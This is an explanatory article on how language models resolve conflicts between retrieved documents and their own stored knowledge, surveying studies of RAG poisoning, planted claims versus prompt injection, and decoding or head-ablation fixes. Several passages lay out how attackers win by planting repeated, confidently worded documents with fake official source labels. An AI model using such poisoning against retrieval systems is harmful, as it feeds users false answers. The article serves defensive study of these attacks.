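# Resolving conflicts between in-context evidence and a model's own knowledge

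## What is a conflict between context and a model's own knowledge?

A large language model is trained on a very large body of text and stores facts from it in its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Researchers call these stored facts the model's parametric knowledge, or its memory. If a user supplies only a question, the model has to answer from memory, and its reply is called a closed-book answer. Most systems in use also supply documents from a database or the web, the results of tools and earlier turns of the conversation, which together with the prompt make up the context. A conflict arises when the context and the memory support different answers to the same question, or when two parts of the context or two parts of the memory do.

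Developers add context partly because memory is hard to correct. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that updating the weights usually means costly retraining, and that editing single facts can alter or erase others. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the weights alone and fetches text instead. As Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe it, a RAG system consists of a knowledge database, a retriever and a language model, and it works in this order:

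1. Retrieve. The retriever converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with a vector for every text in the database. It keeps the k texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
2. Read. The system places those k texts in the context, next to the question.
3. Answer. The model writes a reply with the texts in view.

The similarity score does not measure whether a text is true, so a false passage that matches the question closely will outrank a true one that matches it loosely.

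### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sorted these conflicts into three kinds, and researchers still use their scheme. In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. For example, the model learned that one person runs an agency, but a retrieved news story names another. In an inter-context conflict, two or more documents in the context contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the contradiction is within the model's weights, and it shows up when the model gives different answers to the same question worded differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this last kind mainly to contradictions in the training data and finds very few studies of it.

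In practice, these kinds of conflict overlap. If seven of ten retrieved documents give one name and three give another, the documents are in inter-context conflict, and whichever of the two names the model remembers, some of them also contradict its memory. Intra-memory conflict matters too, because it makes the model's closed-book answer less consistent. A model that gives one name for eight of ten rewordings of a question and another name for the other two has a closed-book answer, but a system should not treat it as certain.

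The word "memory" can be misleading for agents, since many keep a store of notes that their developers also call memory. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tests conflicts between such a store and an agent's written procedures, and classifies them as a form of inter-context conflict. That seems right, because the notes are context that reaches the model as text in its prompt.

Some conflicts involve no error. Augenstein's group separates static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, where the answer depends on one's viewpoint. Who heads an agency is a temporal fact, with one right answer on any given day and possibly a different one next month. For a disputable fact, the best reply may well be to report both sides.

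### Why neither source can always prevail

A model can't always rely on its memory, because its training data ends at a cutoff date. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied that no such thing had happened. That version had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a research center at Columbia University's journalism school, asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid. This time the system searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference almost certainly came from the context.

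Models' outdated answers generally don't come with low confidence. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and labeled each by whether the answer had changed since a given model's cutoff. They tested how well various signals separated changed facts from unchanged ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing methods based on a model's uncertainty, correctness or consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The six models tested, all with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, therefore encoded some information about which facts were likely to have changed, but their confidence didn't reflect it. Reading that information requires access to the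 model's internals, and it doesn't reveal the new answer.

A model's memory can also be wrong from the start. In one example from Elbadry and colleagues, a Llama 2 model named Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook in 2020. The owner was Sharp, and that fact predated the model's 2022 cutoff.

A model that relies too heavily on its own knowledge can be wrong even when its context contains good evidence. In November 2025, according to the news site Storyboard18, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 of the current date by showing it news articles, images and screenshots of search results. The model dismissed them all as fabrications until Karpathy turned on its search tool. Its doubt was not foolish in itself, since the same reply would have been right if someone had faked the articles.

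Always deferring to the documents works no better, because documents can be wrong even when no attacker has tampered with them. Authors make mistakes, and pages stay online after they go out of date. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used successive snapshots of Wikipedia to build questions that each had a current answer and an outdated one, with a passage supporting each. When the context already held the current passage, adding the outdated one cut the scores of mainstream models by at least 20%, even though the test gave them the current date and each document's last-modified date and told them to prefer the most recent information. The models tended to admit that they did not know when they had no relevant passage, but to give a confident wrong answer when they had only the outdated one. These were open models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and newer ones may use dates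 better.

An attacker can also plant documents, writing or altering them so that the system reads them and answers wrongly. Zou and colleagues write that an attacker could edit Wikipedia pages, post fake news, host a malicious website, or use insider access to a company's private database. Models often follow a document that contradicts their own knowledge, and an attacker may need very few such documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports success with a single text per question.

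How often this happens to ordinary users is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four chatbots, found that they did so in 5% of 416 answers. The audit used only 13 prompts on a single day, and its prompts partly differed from NewsGuard's, so the gap between the two figures is hard to interpret. The audit's more useful finding is that references to the Pravda sites appeared almost entirely on narrow topics that reputable outlets had not covered, which it calls data voids. An attacker can supply most of what a search returns on these topics because few honest documents exist.

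Augenstein also cautions that conflicts are rare in text retrieved by real searches, compared with the synthetic datasets on which researchers usually study them. This is reassuring for the average question but less so for an attack, because the attacker chooses the question.

### Planted claims and planted instructions

An attacker who wants a model to give a particular wrong answer can plant either an instruction or a false claim in the documents it reads. Planting an instruction is called prompt injection. Zou and colleagues give the example of a text that tells the model to output a chosen answer whenever it meets a chosen question. This works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A false claim, such as a passage stating that Tim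 Cook is the CEO of OpenAI, contains no command. It works because developers built the model to answer from the documents.

Planted instructions and planted claims call for different defenses. A filter can in principle catch a planted instruction without knowing any facts about the world, because a retrieved web page should not be giving the model instructions. A planted claim has the same form as the sentences the system was looking for, and its only flaw is that it is false. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a passage that states the wrong number of episodes for a television season. The paper's detector, which looks for instructions that clash with the user's intent, caught 14.3% of such false passages before its developers tuned it for planted instructions, and 0.7% afterwards. Even a model that never obeyed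 a retrieved instruction would have to decide which retrieved claims to believe, which is the problem that rules for resolving conflicts address.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes planted claims from poisoned training data, which changes the model's weights. A planted document changes only the text that the retriever searches, so the model's closed-book answer might serve as a check on the documents. This check is weaker if the training data contains the same false claims.

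### The ten-document example

Suppose a user asks a model who heads a certain agency. The model's closed-book answer is A, to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. The retriever then returns ten documents, each naming either A or B. Some are honest, meaning that nobody wrote them to mislead the system, and an attacker planted the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the honest documents are also correct. Consider three cases:

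- **Case 1.** A is right. Seven honest documents name A, and three planted ones name B.
- **Case 2.** A is out of date, and B now heads the agency. Seven honest documents name B, and three planted ones name A.
- **Case 3.** A is right. Four honest documents name A, and six planted ones name B.

The 0.8 is the same in all three cases, which is a realistic assumption given what Elbadry and colleagues found about confidence and outdated facts. In case 2, the attacker wants the system to keep giving the old answer, so they plant documents that agree with the model's memory. Stale pages that nobody planted could just as easily contain the same answer, and the wording may not show whether a document was planted.

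A resolution rule is a function that takes as inputs the closed-book answer with its probability, the documents, and any available information about their sources, such as publisher and date. It outputs either an answer or an abstention. *ReCon* (2026) cites earlier work that calibrates a model to abstain when retrieved passages contain conflicting candidate answers. The inputs do not specify which answer is true or which documents the attacker planted. A model that reads its context and replies without an explicit rule also computes some function of this kind.

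Two measures show how well a rule works. Accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. The two need not add up to one, because a system can also abstain or give a wrong answer the attacker did not choose.

Treating the three cases as three targeted questions gives the following results for some very simple rules.

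| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the closed-book answer | A (right) | A (wrong) | A (right) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Follow the majority of documents | A (right) | B (right) | B (wrong) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Answer if memory and majority agree, otherwise abstain | A (right) | abstains | abstains | 1/3 | 0 |

Trusting memory and trusting the majority do equally well but fail in different cases. Abstaining keeps an attacker from causing a wrong answer but gives the user little help. Ouyang and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, an admission of uncertainty as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, and all three rules average exactly 1/3. The best rule therefore depends on how often each case occurs and how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Following the documents is more accurate than following memory if outdated memories are more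 common than planted majorities, and less accurate if they are rarer.

The first row also shows that the attack success rate can include answers the attack did not cause. A system that ignores its documents entirely still gives the attacker's answer in case 2, and this counts as a success. A fair test compares the rate with how often the same system gives the attacker's answer before anyone plants documents.

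The size of the majority can't reliably distinguish case 2 from case 3. B leads by seven to three in case 2 and by six to four in case 3, but the attacker in case 3 could plant one more document that pushes a document supporting A out of the top ten. The system would then have the same inputs in both cases: a closed-book answer of A at 0.8, seven documents for B and three for A. Since the right answer is B in case 2 and A in case 3, no rule that uses only the closed-book answer and the document counts can be right both times. A rule would also need information about where the documents came from, such as whether the seven that name B have seven independent authors or one.

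## Which source do models follow when left to themselves?

Early experiments gave very different results on which source a model follows when a document contradicts its memory and nobody has told it which to trust. According to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models in a 2021 experiment kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time, while models in a 2023 experiment followed the contradicting document about 96% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the difference between the two experimental designs still matters because it helps explain when a model accepts a false document.

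### Edited passages and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by editing. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, so that the United States declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. They then computed a memorization ratio:

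M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gave the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gave the substituted one. Both shares include only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage.

Their main model was T5, trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, a standard question set, it kept the original answer on up to 20% of the edited passages. After training on NewsQA, which is based on news stories, the figure reached 75%. The model also gave a third answer, usually wrong, on a large share of questions. The memorization ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

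Some of this came from memorizing the training questions. The ratio was highest on questions that T5 had seen in training and much lower on questions whose answers had never appeared there. Training also explains part of the contrast with *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), which reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. That paper's model had trained with many passages per question instead of one, and it relied on the passages most when they reliably contained the answer.

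Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edits themselves made models look stubborn. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the old answer. In their example, a passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. They built their conflicts in four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no documents, and record both its answer and the background it gives in support.
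2. Pick a different answer and have ChatGPT write a passage from scratch that supports it.
3. Use a separate model to check that each text really supports its answer, and discard the pairs that fail.
4. Show the model its own background text and ask again. If its answer changes, discard the question, because its memory was not firm.

The tested model then chose between its memorized answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". Models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly kept to their memory when given name-swapped passages, as T5 often had, but mostly followed the document when the passages were fluent. Xie and colleagues gave both kinds of passage to the same models, so their comparison is better evidence that coherence matters than the gap between 47% and 96%, which also reflects differences in models, training and scoring.

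*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) points the same way in a much larger test. It tested 31 open models on false one-sentence claims, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then on fluent passages of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated the same claims. All 31 models followed the context more often when given the fluent passages, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. Extra length can't explain this in general. Padding the one-sentence claims with unrelated prose about plant cells raised context-following in most models in Pythia, an older family, but in the other families the effect was inconsistent and sometimes strongly negative.

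### One document against the model's memory

Jeripity Venkata gave five recent commercial models a false answer in a single plain sentence rather than a fluent passage, and most of them accepted it almost every time. A bare sentence may work so much better than an edited passage because it has no leftover details that point to the original answer.

The experiment was a test of a broader proposal. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers had compared results from three different situations, or regimes, as if they were one:

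- **A lone document.** The model sees one document and a question. The quality of the document should matter most.
- **Open competition.** The model's own answer is also in play, for example because it has just stated it. How well the model knows the fact should matter most.
- **A task that picks the source.** The prompt asks for an answer from the document, or from the model's own knowledge. That wording should matter most.

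Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions from PopQA, a factual question set built from the Wikidata database, with 150 each about obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, as measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, Jeripity Venkata picked a wrong answer of the right type, such as another film director, and put it into a confident sentence. The main experiment took 8,970 calls to the models, in one pass with no document, one with the sentence alone and two that involved the model's earlier answer. Another 1,000 calls were used to test how the task wording affected replies to 100 of the questions. The table gives the share of replies that followed the false sentence.

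| Model | Sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Same, obscure facts | Same, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

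When the sentence appeared alone, only Llama 4 Maverick resisted it much, mainly on well-known facts. All five models followed it less after answering the question in an earlier turn, although Gemini barely changed. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because a quarter of its replies hedged and gave neither answer.

The form of the conversation mattered too. When a single message told GPT-5.5 what it had answered earlier and then presented the false sentence, it followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. The rate was the same on the 279 questions it had answered correctly with no document, so being able to answer correctly gave it almost no protection. In the two-turn version, where its earlier answer appeared as its own reply, the rate fell to 84.0%. But only that version introduced the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees", so some of the resistance may come from the announcement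 of a conflict rather than from the model's earlier commitment.

The study has other limits. It has one author and uses one dataset, and the questions are mostly about films, books and other creative works. A program scored the replies by looking for matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss short surnames. With no document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so following the sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. The experiment did not vary the quality of the document, so the prediction for a lone document relies on the older studies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

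### Which facts resist correction

Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that models are less likely to abandon well-known facts than obscure ones, at least after stating them. In a regression across the 450 questions, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The effect was clear in four models and weak in Gemini.

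Fouilhé and colleagues found this pattern in 17 of the 31 models they tested on questions about world capitals. They measured how well known a country is by how often its name appears in ordinary text. The pattern disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts well, so that frequency no longer separates strong memories from weak ones. Their word counts may also poorly reflect what those models saw in training.

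How often a fact changes may matter more than how well known it is. Augenstein describes experiments with DynamicQA, a dataset of static, temporal and disputable facts, that measured how far a contradicting passage shifted a model's distribution of answers. Passages about static facts shifted it most. Facts that change regularly were harder to override, and how often a fact changes predicted this better than its popularity did. Users need close to the opposite, because static facts rarely need correcting and a document that contradicts one is probably wrong, whereas a document that contradicts a changeable fact may well be more up to date than the model.

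Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring instability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. The two findings can both be right, because the count covered the whole entry rather than the particular fact. A film's director doesn't change, so edits to the film's entry mostly reflect how active editors are. Augenstein's result is more relevant to questions whose answers can change, such as who heads an agency.

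### When the task decides

Changing the instructions had the largest effect in the three-regime study. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence present, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time. The three commercial models followed the second instruction far better than the two open ones. The prompt also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the warning.

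These instructions also change which answer is right. A user who asks for a summary of a report wants its claims, even the mistaken ones, while a user who asks a model to check the report wants it to use its own knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested this by varying the task while keeping the conflict constant. They first asked a model each question in several wordings and kept only the consistent answers. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. The tasks were to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, or report both views.

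Conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge barely affected copying, but it lowered scores on all the other tasks in each of the six models. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Models also failed in the other direction, letting their own knowledge interfere when they were supposed to use the passage. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with a passage that absurdly contradicted its own knowledge than with one that agreed. Stronger wording in the instructions changed the absolute scores but not these patterns.

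GPT-5.2 failed about two times in three because it used a source that the task had ruled out. Its 33.7% does not measure how often it believed falsehoods, because many of the plausible passages were not false. Sun and colleagues took them from datasets whose questions have more than one acceptable answer. An attacker's passage would still exploit the same weakness, since it would also be plausible text on the right topic.

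This result is also a reason to be cautious about the low rates for commercial models in the last column of the table. An instruction to use memory worked well for GPT-5.5 against one bare sentence, but a similar instruction worked poorly for GPT-5.2 against full, realistic passages. The comparison is loose because the models and questions also differ. Still, developers shouldn't assume that an instruction in the prompt will stop a model from following a well-written document.

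Models can also face this conflict when they judge other models' answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether replies matched a reference answer, and it sometimes marked a reply wrong for contradicting GPT-4o's own knowledge, even though the reply matched the passage it was supposed to reflect. Researchers who use a model to score conflict experiments can therefore introduce another conflict during scoring.

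Even wording that seems unrelated to the choice of source can decide which source a model follows. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false claim about a capital fixed and changed only the phrasing of the question. Qwen3-14B gave its memorized answer 0% of the time in a question-and-answer format, and 95% of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". They gave all the models raw text without the usual chat formatting, so the effect may be smaller in a normal conversation. Still, a single percentage for how often a model trusts its context is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

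### When documents disagree with each other

A retriever usually returns several documents, and when they disagree, a model can favor the ones that match its memory. When Xie and colleagues showed models one passage supporting their memorized answer and another contradicting it, the models tended to keep the memorized answer, though they had mostly abandoned it when shown only the contradicting passage. The model itself had generated the supporting passage, which may have contributed to the result. But Sun and colleagues cite similar findings with real documents: a model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the context.

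To find out what else tips the balance, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed memory from the contest. They used fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, about which no model could have learned anything. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in a single value, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers compared the probability of an answer before and after they attached sources to the tables:

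source preference = P(answer A with source labels) − P(answer A without labels)

One study tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first table. All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An attacker can type any of these labels into a document, so the preference is useful only if the system checks them.

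Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a social media claim and presented the claim in three ways:

- Two identical tables from two different users shifted the preference toward social media by 33.9 points on average, enough to reverse it in every model.
- Two identical tables from the same user shifted it by 30.0 points, although the second table added no new source.
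- One table with both users named in its heading shifted it by only 6.2 points.

The models' answers thus depended far more on the number of copies of a text than on the number of independent sources. Two independent witnesses provide more evidence than one witness heard twice, but these models responded to the two situations almost alike. Instructing the models to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

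Other experiments show that repetition also sways models when the context conflicts with their own knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when a false capital was stated twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size followed the context between 85% and 97% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage could increase a model's reliance on it as much as adding a carefully written explanation did. Attackers can exploit this by planting several copies of one claim.

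The models in *Whose Facts Win?* also rarely declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 8 of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even when neither table had a source and there was no basis for preferring either. The experiment measured answer probabilities without letting the models reason first, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so stronger models that reason at length may abstain more. Asking a model which source it finds more credible doesn't reliably predict which one it will follow. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model significantly preferred one source when asked directly and the other when answering questions.

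### Order and wording

The order of the documents also has an effect. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 samples with conflicting evidence, and tests seven models ranging from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-5. Half of the conflict types have a correct answer, and the models did poorly on them. On misinformation, where a false passage imitates the style of the true evidence, GPT-5 had the best accuracy, at 61.5%. When the conflict came from a flawed chain of reasoning, no model scored above 44.3%.

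The remaining types call for a balanced summary of several valid documents. Yang and colleagues measured each document's contribution by how much more likely the model's summary became when they added that document, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the summary when the documents concerned different people or things with the same name. These samples had about three documents each, so an even share would be roughly a third. The first document's share was 38.4% for answers at different levels of detail and 35.0% for opposing viewpoints, where an even share would be roughly a fifth. Yang and colleagues report that the first document dominated in all seven models, and that shuffling the documents didn't remove the effect.

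The measure's results matched human judgments of balance only moderately, about as well as two human judges agreed with each other. The bias was also measured in summaries and may differ for questions with one right answer. If it carries over, it matters for retrieval, because many systems list documents in order of similarity to the question. A planted document that closely matches the question would then be more likely both to reach the context and to come first.

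How firmly an author words a claim also matters, but not in a simple way. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote each of 3,462 false claims in 19 styles and presented them to open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. After each claim, they asked one yes-or-no question about the true answer and one about the false answer. They counted only facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand, and their analysis covers the sixteen models that answered enough of the facts correctly.

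Hedged claims, such as that the capital of France "might be" London, persuaded models significantly less than average, as did claims phrased as questions and claims reported as someone else's belief. Formal language, commands to remember something, appeals to an authority and the tone people use with small children persuaded them significantly more. Adding "definitely" had no significant effect. Suppositions were also persuasive, but this is less worrying than it looks, because a model that goes along with "Suppose London is the capital of France" may simply be answering within the supposition.

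Evidence from real documents fits only in part. Augenstein reports that models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, probably because it is assertive and to the point, but that references to external sources made little difference. She also finds that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject their context, so models in ordinary use may follow documents even more readily than many of these experiments suggest. A preference for assertive text would also favor attackers, who have no need to hedge as honest writers often do when they are unsure.

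### The rule these habits add up to

Nobody has written these habits into a model as a rule, but a simple formula captures most of them. Give each possible answer x a score, and choose the answer with the highest:

score(x) = m, if x is the closed-book answer, + the sum of the weights of the documents that name x

The number m is the weight of the model's memory, where an ordinary document has weight 1. A document weighs more if it comes first, repeats its claim, has an official-looking source or avoids hedging. No experiment has fitted this rough sketch to data, and real models may not add up evidence so neatly.

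The experiments do suggest a range for m. A lone document usually beats memory, so m is normally less than 1. With one document on each side, memory tends to break the tie, so m is more than 0. Taking m as 0.5 and giving every document a weight of 1, the formula produces these scores in the three cases of the ten-document example:

| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A is right; three planted documents name B | 7.5 | 3 | A (right) |
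| 2. B is right; three planted documents name A | 3.5 | 7 | B (right) |
| 3. A is right; six planted documents name B | 4.5 | 6 | B (wrong) |

With equal weights, the model gives the same answers as the majority rule. But the attacker controls how the planted documents look. If each one weighs more than about 2.2 ordinary documents, the attacker also wins case 2, where the model's memory already agrees with the planted answer. Above 2.5, the attacker wins case 1 as well, and the model is wrong every time. It is not known whether an attacker can reach such weights in a set of ten documents, but repetition, confident wording and a false label are all easy to add. A true majority rule, which counts each document equally however it is written, would still get cases 1 and 2 right.

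Giving memory more weight would help in some cases and hurt in others. If m were between 2 and 4, the model would get all three cases right at equal weights, but only because of the particular numbers in the example. If one more planted document displaced an honest one in case 3, the inputs would match those of case 2, and no value of m could get both right. m also rises when the model has already stated its answer, as an agent might do before it searches, and it may be higher for facts that change often, such as who heads an agency. Memory may therefore weigh more than usual in case 2, where it is out of date.

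## Can training or decoding teach a model which source to follow?

A developer can push a model toward either its context or its memory by editing the model's internals, adjusting its word probabilities as it writes, or training it further. Getting the model to rely on the right source for a particular question is much harder, and an attacker who plants documents benefits whenever it relies on the wrong one.

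### Memory heads and context heads

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, for example from a name in a document to the place where the answer will go. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and researchers associate it with the recall of stored facts. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false claim about a capital and read off a provisional prediction after every layer. In every model family, the remembered city and the false one separated decisively only in the second half of the layers.

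*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that one attention head can promote both the answer a model remembers and the answer in its context. Earlier researchers had sorted heads into memory heads, which do the first, and context heads, which do the second. If those roles were fixed, a developer could switch off the memory heads to make a model follow its documents, or the context heads to make it ignore them. Li, Chen and Tong switched off heads one at a time in Gemma, a small open model, and measured how the probability of the false answer in the context changed. The table shows the four heads that ranked as the strongest memory heads when the conflicting context was a single false sentence.

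| Head switched off (layer, head) | Single false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads had been suppressing the false answer when the model read the single sentence, but two of them had been promoting it when the model read the fluent passage. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the input each head receives from earlier layers, which depends on the text.

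Switching off more attention heads can also undo part of the gain from switching off a few. With the fluent passage in its context, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 with the single most useful head switched off and to 0.24 with the best three off, but fell to 0.14 with ten off.

Because attackers choose the style of their false documents, a developer who tests an edit on one style therefore can't assume it will work on the others they might use. Removing attention heads can also damage ordinary recall. In one model that Li and colleagues tested, an earlier head-removal method called PH3 raised accuracy against fluent false passages from 0.2% to 42.4%, but cut accuracy on questions with no conflict from 78.1% to 61.2%. Their method, JUICE, uses only heads that helped under every type of conflict they tried. It runs the model once to record those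 heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies added. JUICE did best in most of their tests and can steer a model toward either the context or its own knowledge, but the developer has to choose which.

ParamMute acts on the feed-forward networks instead. Its developers found that some networks in the middle and later layers were unusually active when a model's answer contradicted a relevant, accurate retrieved passage. ParamMute suppresses these networks so that the model relies more on the passage. This is a reasonable fix for a model that ignores good documents, but if the passage is false, the suppressed networks may be the ones that would have helped the model reject it.

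### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it picks each word. The model scores the possible next words twice, once with the context and once without, and CAD combines the scores:

new score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. *CoCoA* (2025) describes such methods as aiming to promote words grounded in the context and penalize words supported only by the model's memory.

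Suppose the model remembers A and a document names B. With the document, B scores 2 and A scores 1. Without it, B scores 0 and A scores 3. A model converts scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so ordinary decoding gives B a probability of 0.73. With a = 1, the new scores are:

- B: 2 × 2 − 0 = 4
- A: 2 × 1 − 3 = −1

The probability of B rises to 0.99. Much of that rise comes from subtracting the high score A had without the document, so the more confident the model is in a remembered answer, the more CAD lowers that answer's score. If a less persuasive document left A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, the ordinary model would answer A with a probability of 0.73. CAD would change the scores to 1 for A and 2 for B, and the model would answer B. A planted document that doesn't change the ordinary model's answer can therefore change it when the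 model uses CAD.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that CAD and several of its successors are all versions of one formula:

new score = w × score with context + (1 − w) × score without context

Here w = 0 means memory alone, w = 1 is ordinary decoding and w = 2 is CAD with a = 1. In the worked example, B overtakes A at w = 0.75, so w should be below 0.75 if A is right and above it if B is right.

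Jiang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. For each model, they separated facts it reliably knew from facts it reliably got wrong, and paired them with false and true contexts respectively. The results for Llama3-8B, scored by exact match with the right answer, were:

| Setting | Memory wrong, context right | Memory right, context wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone (w = 0) | 2% | 92% |
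| w = 0.75 | 71% | 18% |
| Ordinary decoding (w = 1) | 59.5% | 4.5% |
| CAD (w = 2) | 21.8% | 0.8% |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) did worse than ordinary decoding even when the context was right, partly because strong settings damaged the generated text. Llama3-8B kept writing after it had given the answer, and another model shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Both outputs fail an exact-match test.

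A natural improvement is to vary the strength with the size of the conflict. At each word, AdaCAD sets a to a measure of how far the predictions with and without context differ. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that such a measure can detect a disagreement but doesn't identify which side is right. They tested this with GRACE, a benchmark that keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. When the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD's average strength was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

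Pham Van and Tran looked at 267 wrong contexts for questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer unaided. The ordinary model gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, compared to 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. All three were right only 11% to 13% of the time, so CAD and AdaCAD mainly turned abstentions into errors. Yet when the context was right, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested on that model, so an evaluation that used only accurate documents would have ranked it first.

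Jiang and colleagues' method compares the model's confidence with and without the context. If the model's top word is more probable with the context, the method shifts the output further toward the context. Otherwise, it shifts the output back toward memory. Across four models, this raised accuracy on known facts with false contexts from 1–5% to 16–33%. In the matching tests with true contexts, accuracy fell by at most about four points, except for one model that lost 12 points on Natural Questions.

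Even the best of these models failed two-thirds of the time. The false contexts were also made by swapping names, and models resist such swaps more easily than fluent passages. Confidence is a weak guide to which source is right, since models are often confident in outdated memories and an attacker can write a document that makes a model confident in a false answer. The method also needs access to word probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model that returns only text.

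### Training for faithfulness and training to choose

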